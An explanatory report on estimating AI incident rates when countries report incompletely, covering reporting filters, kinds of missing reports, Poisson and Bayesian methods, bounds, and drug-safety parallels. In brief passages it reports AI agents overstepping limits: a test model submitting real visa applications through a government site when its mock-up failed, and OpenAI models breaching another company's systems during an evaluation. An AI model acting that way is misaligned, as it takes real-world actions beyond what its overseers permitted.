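# Judging AI safety claims when only some countries report incidents

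## How national safety reports come to be incomplete

In national safety reporting, a state, or a body acting for it, tells other states or an international organisation about dangerous events and activities on its territory. States do this for nuclear material and for work with dangerous pathogens, and several governments now want to do it for artificial intelligence. AI safety reports list incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or took a serious unintended action. Reporting rules differ on whether to count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

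Suppose two countries run similar AI systems, and in the same year one reports twenty incidents and the other reports none. The second country may be safer, but it may also use its systems less, have nobody monitoring them, or have a ministry that never sent in the form. Anyone deciding which country is safer needs to know why the second one reported none.

No international programme yet obliges states to submit comparable reports of AI incidents. The nearest thing is a pilot, modelled on aviation, that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed on 28 October 2026. Participating countries would agree on common incident categories and securely exchange information about incidents and near misses, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border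 AI Incident Reports* (2026) noted that participation would be voluntary and would respect security and commercial sensitivities, and that the meeting's hosts, Finland and Norway, did not say that anyone had accepted the idea. A month earlier, Wong and other leaders had called on governments to share reports of serious incidents. The United States and China were not part of that initiative, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). Those two countries agreed the same week to set up their own channel for AI incidents, Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported, though a bilateral channel would not necessarily give other countries access to the reports.

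*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found only three jurisdictions with AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026: the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. Elsewhere, companies largely decide how, when and what to report, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes.

### Six places to lose an incident

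Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and its entry in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. They were writing about databases that draw mostly on news stories. A national report has much the same filters, plus one more at the end, because a government must also decide to send what it has collected.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an incident at the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic was testing whether a model could complete a mock-up of a US government form. The mock-up would not load, so the model went to the State Department's public site and used the real form instead. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. The incident became public,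 but it could have been filtered out at several points.

An incident can't be reported until somebody notices it, and a log entry showing that a form was submitted could easily be mistaken for a successful test. Automated monitoring catches only some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sometimes nobody notices an incident until a problem at another firm prompts a search. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how, after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Before that search, those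 incidents would have been missing from every country's total.

Next, someone has to recognize that an AI caused the problem. A visa officer looking at a half-empty application would suspect a careless applicant long before an AI model under test. A record then has to survive until someone investigates, which is not guaranteed with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' memory systems may not let an investigator trace what happened. Disclosure depended on Anthropic, which itself reported the episode to the government.

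After an incident is disclosed, someone still has to add it to a database. Databases that draw on the press favour events that are novel or emotive, or that involve measurable harm such as a death, and they tend to miss technical ones, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They also over-represent large, English-speaking AI actors, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own data. Compilers differ widely in how many cases they pick up. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,331 child-related incidents from three public repositories. With duplicates excluded, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

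Finally, reporting systems define incidents differently, so an event that counts in one may not count in another. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so 20 unprocessed visa applications would probably not count. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" and could include them. When OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

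Nobody has measured the pass rates of these filters for AI, so the rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Each rate is the number of incidents that pass a filter divided by the number that reach it.

| Filter | What has to happen | Illustrative pass rate | Left of 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm or the unintended action | 70% | 700 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 80% | 560 |
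| Recording | A record exists and survives | 90% | 504 |
| Disclosure | Someone who has the record reports it | 40% | 202 |
| Capture | The compiler picks up the report | 60% | 121 |
| Scope | The event fits the definition | 70% | 85 |

Multiplying the six rates gives the reporting probability, the chance that an incident ends up in the record, which here is about 8.5%. None of the six rates is shockingly low, and only disclosure is below one half. Even a system that passed 90% of incidents at every filter would lose nearly half of them, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53.

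The incidents that reach the record are also a skewed sample. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral as an incident likely to be recorded. Their example of one likely to be missed is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern. If the first kind of incident passes each of the six filters 95% of the time and the second kind 50% of the time, 74% of the first kind reach the record and 1.6% of the second. A less than twofold difference at each filter becomes a 47-fold difference in the share recorded. A country that uses AI mostly to score loans and sort benefit claims will then look much safer than one whose citizens mostly chat with bots in English, regardless of how much harm occurs in either.

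### What a missing report can look like

A spreadsheet of national totals will often show the same zero for countries that did quite different things. Five cases need separate names:

- A *non-report*: no report arrives at all. A state joins the programme and the deadline passes without a submission.
- A *blank report*: a form arrives with some or all of its fields empty. The ministry fills in its address and leaves the box for loss-of-control events untouched.
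- A *nil report*: the form states explicitly that there was nothing to report. The ministry writes "no incidents in 2026" in the same box.
- A *partial report*: the form has real content but omits part of what it should cover. A state lists incidents at private companies and leaves out its military laboratories.
- A *confidential report*: the information exists and some recipients have it, but the public does not. Of the 71 states that submitted their annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2010, only 14 agreed to have them placed on the convention's website, Ralf Trapp pointed out in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *What reporting requirements do we need for the BWC?* (2011).

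Only a nil report commits a government to the claim that nothing happened, and a later discovery can prove that claim false. Leaving the box empty commits it to very little. A partial report is probably the easiest to misread, because the entries it contains make it look complete. Confidentiality hides incidents from outside readers, though the governments that receive the reports may know a good deal about them.

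### Why states leave gaps

National reports are often incomplete because many ministries have nobody with time to collect the information. In the BioWeapons Prevention Project forum, Eucharia Kenya and Margaret Muturi wrote that few declarations came from sub-Saharan Africa because officials saw little relevance in the subject compared with food, health care and schools. Kenya sent its first declaration in 2010. Some of these states may also have had little to declare. The Hamburg Research Group for Biological Arms Control argued in the same forum that a country without life-science capabilities should only have to supply basic information, perhaps every five years. The same would apply to a country that barely uses AI agents.

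Differing definitions of an incident lead to gaps between the reports of governments that are all trying to be honest, and to disagreements over how to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. One regulator could record the visa applications as a single incident and another as twenty. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked a high-level Security Council meeting in September 2026 for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

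Other gaps are deliberate but not dishonest. Governments withhold terrorism-related incidents on national security grounds, as Mengesha and colleagues note, and companies withhold incidents for commercial reasons. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes a collective action problem: a developer that shares its incidents bears the reputational damage alone unless it can trust competitors to share theirs. A government that hosts a national AI champion has a similar reason to wait for others to go first. Confidential reporting channels are the usual remedy, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends considering them for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the standard example, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. Such channels can improve safety without giving outsiders a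 more complete public record.

Fear of liability can discourage organisations from even recording incidents. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), organisations are unsure of their legal position both when they document an incident and when they share it. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer that nobody writes a record, and a later reporting duty cannot recover information that was never recorded.

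Some governments and companies also conceal incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws the lesson from aviation that operators, regulators and accident investigators need to be separate institutions, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A state that funds an AI laboratory, supervises it and writes the national report lacks this separation. Concealment is hard to distinguish from innocent causes of incomplete reporting, though, because an overworked ministry can submit the same empty form as a secretive one.

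### Counts and rates

A count is a number of reported incidents. A rate is the number of incidents that happened per unit of activity, and the rate is what people usually mean when they ask which country's systems are safer. The activity is the exposure: hours that AI agents worked, conversations held, patients treated. The two are connected by a simple identity:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

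If agents in the country with twenty reports worked 10 million hours and half of its incidents were reported, about 40 incidents happened, or 4 per million hours. If a neighbour sent five reports from 1 million hours of work and one in four of its incidents was reported, about 20 incidents happened there, or 20 per million hours. The neighbour looks safer because it has a quarter as many reports, but its incident rate is five times as high.

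For the country that reported none, the identity is more useful for forecasting how many reports to expect. If that country had the first country's true rate of 4 incidents per million hours, 1 million hours of activity a year and a one in ten chance of reporting each incident, it would send 0.4 reports a year on average. If incidents occur independently, it would send none in about two years out of three, so its zero would be unremarkable. If it also matched the first country in exposure and reporting probability, the forecast would be twenty reports, and a zero would be close to impossible unless its rate were much lower. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two rival hypotheses, measures this difference. A zero is therefore good evidence of safety only where there was plenty of activity and any incidents would very likely have been reported.

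The number of harmful incidents can rise even as the rate of harm falls. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who came to them for support. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, they then estimated that harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The estimate relies heavily on one company's data to represent the whole industry, and their model gives only a 58.6% weight to the conclusion that the rate fell while use grew.

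They also argue that trends are more reliable than levels, because a stable reporting bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods using the same method. But the bias may change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI increases the number of reported incidents, while coverage of individual incidents may thin out as AI becomes routine. There is no reason to expect the bias to cancel out between countries. Two states with different press freedom, liability law and staffing will have different reporting probabilities, and the ratio of their incident counts will include that difference.

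Exposure can be measured in principle, though for most kinds of AI harm the data do not exist or are not public. The reporting probability is harder to estimate because it depends on how many incidents were never recorded. A country's own reports do not contain that number, so estimating it requires a second source, such as an inspection, a survey or an independent list of the same events.

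## A worked example: ten states, four of which report

An invented example shows how much an analyst can work out without a second source. Ten states join a reporting programme, and in each, AI agents work 100 million hours in the first year. State A reports 12 incidents, B reports 6 and C reports 2. D sends a nil report. The other six send nothing. The example is easier than real life because exposure is the same in every state and everyone knows it.

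Dividing each count by 100 million hours gives reported rates of 0.12 incidents per million hours for A, 0.06 for B, 0.02 for C and zero for D, an average of 0.05. A newspaper would probably rank D safest and A most dangerous, and omit the six states that don't report. That ranking may be right, but it depends on several assumptions, none of which comes from the reports.

### Two unknowns in one count

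*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) sets out the two-step model that statisticians usually use for incomplete counts. First, incidents happen at random at some true rate, so the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that are rare relative to the opportunities for them. Its mean is the true rate times the exposure. Second, each incident has the same chance of reaching the report, independently of the others. The reported count then also follows a Poisson distribution. Its mean is the expected number of reports, which is still the true rate times the exposure times the reporting probability. The distribution also shows how far a count is likely to stray from that mean by chance.

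Several quite different situations could have produced A's 12 reports:

| Reporting probability | A's true rate per million hours | Incidents expected | Reports expected | Chance of exactly 12 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 12 | 12 | 11.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 24 | 12 | 11.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 48 | 12 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 120 | 12 | 11.4% |

The last column is the same in every row, so an auditor who had only A's report couldn't tell which row is true. With more annual reports, the auditor could estimate the product of rate and reporting probability more precisely, but still couldn't estimate either one separately.

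Bradshaw and Blei (2024) studied this problem in real data in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*. US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported to them each year. Of 11,369 annual records from 2014 to 2019, 42% were zeros, including some from colleges with as many as 36,000 students. The national total rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, which could have meant more assaults or more students willing to report them.

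Claiming to know nothing about either quantity doesn't help. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data. Bradshaw and Blei cite an earlier result that some standard vague priors lead to an infinite expected number of events. They therefore took their priors from a national survey that asks people about crimes, including crimes they didn't report to the police. With these priors, their model suggested that the reporting rate had been rising.

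*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) does something similar for tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil, where outside studies had estimated that 84% to 91% of cases were detected nationally. It uses unemployment and crowded housing to help explain how much disease a region had, and how promptly patients were treated as a sign of how well the region detected cases. The analyst has to decide whether each variable affects the disease or the reporting, because the model cannot determine this. Anyone modelling AI incidents would face the same problem, since a state with a large AI industry might have more incidents per hour or just more engineers who notice them.

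Repeated reports of one event can also help estimate the reporting rate, as in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022). A related method, capture-recapture, estimates a total from the overlap between two lists. The ten states supply one list each, with no duplicates.

### How much D's zero rules out

D reported nothing, but its true rate need not be zero. If the expected number of reports from D is *m*, the Poisson probability of receiving none is e^(−m). By convention, analysts set the upper limit at the value of *m* that would have left only a 5% chance of a zero. Solving e^(−m) = 0.05 gives m = −ln 0.05, or about 3. The 95% upper limit on D's true rate is therefore

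3 ÷ (exposure × reporting probability)

With full reporting, the limit is 3 incidents in 100 million hours, or 0.03 per million. If only a quarter of D's incidents reach its report, the limit rises to 0.12, the same as A's reported rate. If only a tenth do, it rises to 0.3. An outsider who knows nothing about D's reporting probability can't set a limit.

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero mortality in a series of operations. After *n* patients without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a textbook case about a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients to receive a new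 agent had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. So 167 patients were too few to show that the new agent was even as safe as the old one.

When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. For D, the first question is about the reporting probability and the second is about the exposure. In a clinical trial, the reporting probability may be fairly high because the staff are looking for reactions. But regulatory guidance advises against using reports that doctors volunteer after a drug goes on sale to calculate how often a side effect occurs, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. National AI reports could resemble either trial reports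 or volunteered ones, depending on who is looking for incidents.

*Missing data as data* argues that if 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary must be rare there, whereas the same answer from 10% of residents proves much less. This assumes that the residents who answer are telling the truth. Concluding from a state's nil report that incidents are rare there also requires honest reporting, and requires that the ministry has heard from most of the organisations that run agents.

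Comparing D with A is easier than measuring either one, provided that both report equally well. If they also had the same true rate, each of the 12 reported incidents would be equally likely to come from A or D. The chance that all 12 came from A would be (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 4,000, so A would look more dangerous. But if an incident in A is four times as likely to be reported as one in D, each report has a four in five chance of coming from A even when the true rates are equal. The chance that all 12 come from A is then (4/5)¹², or about 7%, which is not remarkable. C and D are hard to separate even with equal reporting, because if their true rates were the same, two reports would both come from C one time in four.

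The limit of 0.03 also depends on incidents being independent, and AI incidents may well not be. One faulty update can cause the same failure in many places at once. If every fault in D caused four incidents at once, a count of zero would rule out more than about three faults, or 12 incidents, so the upper limit would be 0.12 per million hours even with perfect reporting.

### Filling in the six silent states

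To estimate a total for all ten states, an analyst has to put some number in the six empty places. Three simple choices give very different answers:

| Assumption about the six silent states | Total if states report every incident | Total if a quarter of incidents are reported |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents | 20 | 80 |
| The reporters' average, 5 reportable incidents each | 50 | 200 |
| A's rate, 12 reportable incidents each | 92 | 368 |

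The right-hand column assumes that states report a quarter of their incidents, so it multiplies both the reported incidents and the figures borrowed from them by four. In drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests the cruder approach of repeating a calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten. D's nil report stays at zero when multiplied, so D adds nothing to any total in the table, even though its report is compatible with up to 12 incidents if it reports a quarter of them.

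The totals range from 20 to 368, and all of them are consistent with the same ten envelopes. Without misquoting any report, someone who wanted to call AI safe could cite the top left figure and someone who wanted a moratorium the bottom right.

The reporters' average is the right figure to use if the missing reports are *missing at random*, meaning that whether a state's figure is missing is unrelated to how large the figure is. This would be true if a computer failure had wiped out six submissions. The four surviving reports would then be a fair, if small, sample of the ten.

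Figures can also be missing because of their values. A government with 40 incidents may prefer to send nothing, in which case the states that report tend to have fewer incidents than the rest and the estimate of 50 is too low. Or an official with no incidents to list may not bother with the form, and then 50 is too high. All three explanations are consistent with the same four reports, so nobody can use those reports to choose between them.

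Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers assume data are missing at random far more often than they can justify. In his view, the assumption is secure only in an ideal randomised experiment, where the researcher controls which outcomes go unobserved. National governments choose whether to report, which is far from random assignment. A weaker assumption is that, among states with similar staffing and press freedom, silence is unrelated to incidents. That is more believable, but with only four states reporting, a silent state may have no similar reporting state to be compared with.

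Manski's alternative is *partial identification*. The analyst first works out the range of values that fit the data without doubtful assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The range that needs no assumptions about the missing data is called the worst-case bounds.

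For some questions, the worst-case bounds are quite informative. Suppose an analyst asks what share of the ten states had more than ten incidents, and takes the four reports as complete. Of the four reporting states, only A did. If none of the six states that didn't report had more than ten, the share is 10%, and if all six did, it is 70%. The range is 60 percentage points wide, the same as the share of states whose figures are missing. This follows from a general result that Manski derives, and it holds because each missing state can add at most one to the count.

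A total has no such ceiling. A silent state could have had 40 incidents or 4,000, and the other states' reports can't rule out either. The worst-case lower bound on the total is 20, assuming that the reported incidents are real and nobody counted them twice. Adding more states would not help if the same proportion stayed silent. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that a larger sample shrinks ordinary sampling error, but only better data, such as a smaller share of missing reports, can narrow the worst-case bounds.

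An upper bound therefore has to come from an assumption, and some assumptions are easier to defend than others. Manski and Molinari (2020) give an example in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population. With no assumption about everyone else, the share of people who had been infected could have been almost anything from 0 to 100%. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was reasonable because tests went mostly to people with symptoms or a known contact. Together with a range for the accuracy of the tests, this assumption narrowed the share to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

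The equivalent assumption in the ten-state example is that the silent states had no more incidents on average than the reporters. If the four reporters disclosed every incident, the total would then lie between 20 and 50. This assumption was credible for Covid tests because testing targeted the sick. A reporting programme does not target the states with the most incidents, and those states may be the least willing to take part. If the silent states had at least as many incidents on average as the reporters, the total would be 50 or more, with no upper limit. The only total consistent with both assumptions is 50, which is also the answer under missing at random. The middle row of the table therefore requires silence to be unrelated to incidents, or its biases to cancel exactly, even though it looks like a compromise.

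### Borrowing from other states

The rule of three uses only D's own report. An analyst who believes D resembles the other states can also use their reports, by turning them into a prior for D's true rate. This is called pooling, or borrowing strength.

The gamma distribution is a convenient prior because updating it takes only addition. One of its two parameters acts like a number of incidents and the other like exposure, here in millions of hours. Gamma(1, 20) carries as much weight as having seen one incident in 20 million hours. Its mean is 1/20, or 0.05 per million hours, the average for the four reporting states. D adds no incidents and 100 million hours, which gives Gamma(1, 120), with a mean of 1/120, or about 0.008. If only a quarter of D's incidents reach its report, its 100 million hours count as 25 million hours of full reporting, and the result is Gamma(1, 45), with a mean of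 about 0.022.

| What the state sends | 95% upper limit from its own report | Mean after pooling | 95% upper limit after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nil report, full reporting | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Nil report, a quarter reported | 0.12 | 0.022 | 0.067 |
| Nothing | none | 0.05 | 0.15 |

*All figures are incidents per million agent-hours.*

Pooling gives a usable best guess. D's report alone gives either zero, which is implausible, or an upper limit, which is not a best guess. Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should use such prior knowledge openly instead of relying on a cautious limit. For the contrast agent, they suggest a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit falls to about 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

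They also show that a cautious limit can backfire. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave a high, seemingly cautious limit for the false-positive rate, which made her result look more like a false alarm and put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%. A prior based on expert advice put the chance at 5.3%. A regulator who judged A against D would have a similar problem. A's reported rate is four times D's if D's rate is set at the cautious limit of 0.03, but about 14 times D's if it is set at the pooled estimate of 0.008.

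However, the prior has a large influence when the count is zero. Gamma(0.5, 10) also has a mean of 0.05, but it would put D's rate after full reporting at 0.0045, about half the earlier figure. The example also counts D's zero twice, because the average of 0.05 used for the prior includes it. Leaving D out raises the prior mean to 0.067 and hardly changes the result, but the difference could matter with fewer or more unequal states.

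Borrowing does more harm when the states are not alike. The reported counts suggest that the four reporters differ, either in their true rates or in their reporting. If all four had the same expected number of reports, a spread as wide as 12, 6, 2 and 0 would occur only about once in a thousand tries. Assuming that they are nearly alike would make the worst state look better than it is. For example, a strong prior such as Gamma(20, 400), which has the same mean of 0.05, lowers A's estimated rate from 0.12 to 0.064. A's excess over that mean shrinks from 0.07 to 0.014, so if A's systems really are worse, pooling has hidden 80% of the difference.

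Borrowing from other states also carries their reporting failures into the pooled estimate. The prior mean of 0.05 is a typical true rate only if A, B and C report every incident. If they too report only a quarter of their incidents, the prior mean should be 0.2, and D's pooled estimate rises from 0.022 to 0.033.

Borrowing is most tempting and least safe for silent states. The bottom row of the table contains only the prior, since there is no report to update it. A silent state with 400 incidents a year would get the same estimate of 0.05 as one with none, and would keep it as long as it stayed silent. Manski makes the same criticism of any analysis that assumes different groups share one distribution, because the assumption can greatly narrow the range of answers and will mislead if it is not credible. Pooling regions of one country that share a notification system is easier to defend than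 pooling governments that each chose whether to take part.

### Applying these ideas to real AI incidents

Real AI incident data lack even the exposure figures available for the ten states. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares growth rates instead. One index combines several signs of trouble, including entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits and companies' content-moderation figures. Another combines measures of use, such as active users and spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80% over the period. The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 variants that left out one or two of the data sources.

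The ratio tracks the true rate multiplied by the reporting probability. If the true rate had stayed constant, the reporting probability would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level to produce the same decline. That seems a large drop for two years, so some real improvement per unit of use is plausible. But the report suggests that under-reporting has been growing, and it gives no estimate of an absolute incident rate because the sources measure such different things.

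In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow from agencies that track epidemics with patchy case counts. They sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". Before assigning a phase, they try to correct the counts for exposure, reporting delay and media attention.

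They handle exposure by looking for a denominator for each type of incident. Self-driving cars have a good one, because California makes companies report the miles their test vehicles drive. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), they use the number of GitHub users who have bookmarked eight popular tools, with older bookmarks counting for less. This measures interest in the software, and nobody knows how closely it follows the number of deepfakes people make.

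The correction for delay uses an estimate of how long incidents usually take to reach the AI Incident Database to scale up the counts for the most recent months. The average delay was 170 days for self-driving incidents, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. This correction can account for incidents that are reported late, but not for those that are never reported, because they have no delay to measure.

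To adjust for media attention, they included Google searches for "deepfake" in the model, so that a rise in incidents during a burst of public interest counts for less. The estimated effect of searches was not statistically significant. The adjustment could also overcorrect, because a wave of real incidents prompts people to search. They made no such adjustment for self-driving cars, on the grounds that bursts of coverage were short.

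California also requires companies to report every collision involving a self-driving test vehicle, so Abraham and colleagues could check their method against a much more complete record, and the method did badly. From 2019 to early 2025, the AI Incident Database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12 and was not statistically significant, even allowing for delays of up to six months. The phases that the method assigned from the database matched those from the state's record in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. In October 2023 the self-driving company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell to almost none, but incidents in the database rose because the story was in the news.

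The comparison has limits because a database of newsworthy failures and a register of every scrape were meant to list different events. Whether the Poisson model suits AI incidents also depends on what one counts. Abraham and colleagues found that it fitted self-driving incidents fairly well when they dated each one by when it happened. The variance was 1.2 times the mean, and in a Poisson distribution the two are equal. Elsewhere in the paper they give a variance at least 12 times the mean, apparently because they counted by report date. A single crash can generate dozens of articles in one month, so counting articles as incidents would set far too tight a limit on a state that reported none.

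Abraham and colleagues conclude that a statistical model cannot determine the phase on its own, and that a panel of experts should decide with the model's help. They demonstrate this by reading the database entries on self-driving cars and identifying when Waymo and Cruise, the main operators, expanded or withdrew. It is a sensible exercise but a weak test, because they had already studied California's collision record. They also acknowledge that they found changes in how much the cars drove, not in how dangerous each mile was.

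They describe their results as reporting patterns, not true incident rates. In the ten-state example, even a perfect denominator would give them only the true rate multiplied by the reporting probability. Their corrections for delay and media attention account for changes in reporting over time, but not for its overall level or for differences between countries. A country whose press never covered AI failures would stay in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase no matter how many failures it had.

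## Drug and hospital safety reports: measuring what goes unreported

Drug regulators have been estimating the reporting probability for decades, because they rely on side-effect reports that doctors and patients can easily neglect to send. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968, a few years after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children. In each member country, the health ministry or another authority establishes a national centre, which must regularly send its reports to a shared database called VigiBase (Uppsala Monitoring Centre, *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*). *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) counted 42.4 million reports in VigiBase at the end of 2025, from more than 160 member countries. Each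 report records someone's suspicion that a medicine harmed a patient.

Countries report suspected adverse drug reactions at very different rates. Dhakal (2025), in *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, cites an earlier analysis in which high-income countries sent between 3 and 613 reports per million inhabitants a year, and low-income countries between 0 and 21. In 2015 Cape Verde sent 165 per million and Tanzania fewer than 2, according to *Effectiveness of a structured stimulated spontaneous safety monitoring of medicines reporting program*. Dhakal found that a development index combining health, education and income, adjusted for inequality, explained about 46% of the variation between countries.

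Different countries use different medicines, so some of the gap could be real. A single product sold worldwide makes a better test. *Descriptive Analyses of mRNA-1273 (Moderna COVID-19 vaccine) Spontaneous Reports by Geographic Regions* (Emile-Backer, Khamamkar and colleagues, 2023), a study by Moderna employees, compared where the company's vaccine went with where the reports came from. Europe received 28.9% of 1.65 billion doses and accounted for 52% of 686,515 reported cases, or about 75 per 100,000 doses. North America reported about 40 per 100,000. Asia received 21.9% of the doses, but all regions outside Europe and North America together accounted for only 9% of the cases, so Asia's rate was at most about 17 per 100,000. Judging by these reports alone, the same vaccine looks at least four times as harmful in Europe as in Asia. Some doses may never have been given, and the age of recipients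 varied, but a difference in reporting is the more likely explanation for most of the gap.

Reporting rates in rich countries with similar health systems aren't safely comparable either. *Frequency and Associations of Adverse Reactions of COVID-19 Vaccines* shows that the US system received fewer reports of adverse reactions per 100,000 vaccinated people than the EU system, although the two had vaccinated similar shares of their populations against Covid in 2021.

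### Going to look for the missing reports

Somebody has to look for side effects to find out how many go unreported. For *Active surveillance study of adverse events following immunisation of children* (2017), Danova, Kocourkova and Celko read patient records from 49 Czech children's practices and noted every adverse event after a routine vaccination. They found 209 events per 100,000 doses. The national drug agency had received reports of 34 per 100,000, about one in six.

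Other researchers follow patients on a ward or send questionnaires to everyone who prescribed a new drug. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared reactions found in an active study, per 10,000 daily doses used, with spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses marketed. Patients don't use every dose sold, so the second denominator is a little too large and makes under-reporting look slightly worse than it is.

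In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies of hospitals and general practice in 12 countries. For each study, they took the percentage of reactions found by intensive data collection that never reached a local, regional or national reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

That range sounds narrow, but it isn't once an analyst uses it to correct a count:

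| Under-reporting | Reporting probability | Reactions behind 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 18% | about 560 |
| 94% | 6% | about 1,670 |
| 98% | 2% | 5,000 |

The largest corrected total is nine times the smallest, and half of the estimates lie outside this range altogether.

Doctors often fail to report even serious drug reactions. In five general practice studies, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious or severe ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious or severe reactions was still 95%. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

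Reporting rates vary even more across individual studies of severe reactions, so severity alone is a poor guide to whether a reaction was reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

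Hazell and Shakir's 94% figure comes from studies that are all at least twenty years old, and many countries have since made it easier for patients to report for themselves. The review of hospital practice still cites the pair for the extent of underreporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a different review, from 2009, about why professionals fail to report.

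The "true" counts also contain errors. A records search misses reactions that nobody wrote down, which makes reporting look more complete than it is. It may also count illnesses that followed a dose but weren't caused by it, which doctors had no reason to report. The 94% figure is therefore not exact or fixed, but these studies make it hard to believe that most reactions reach a regulator.

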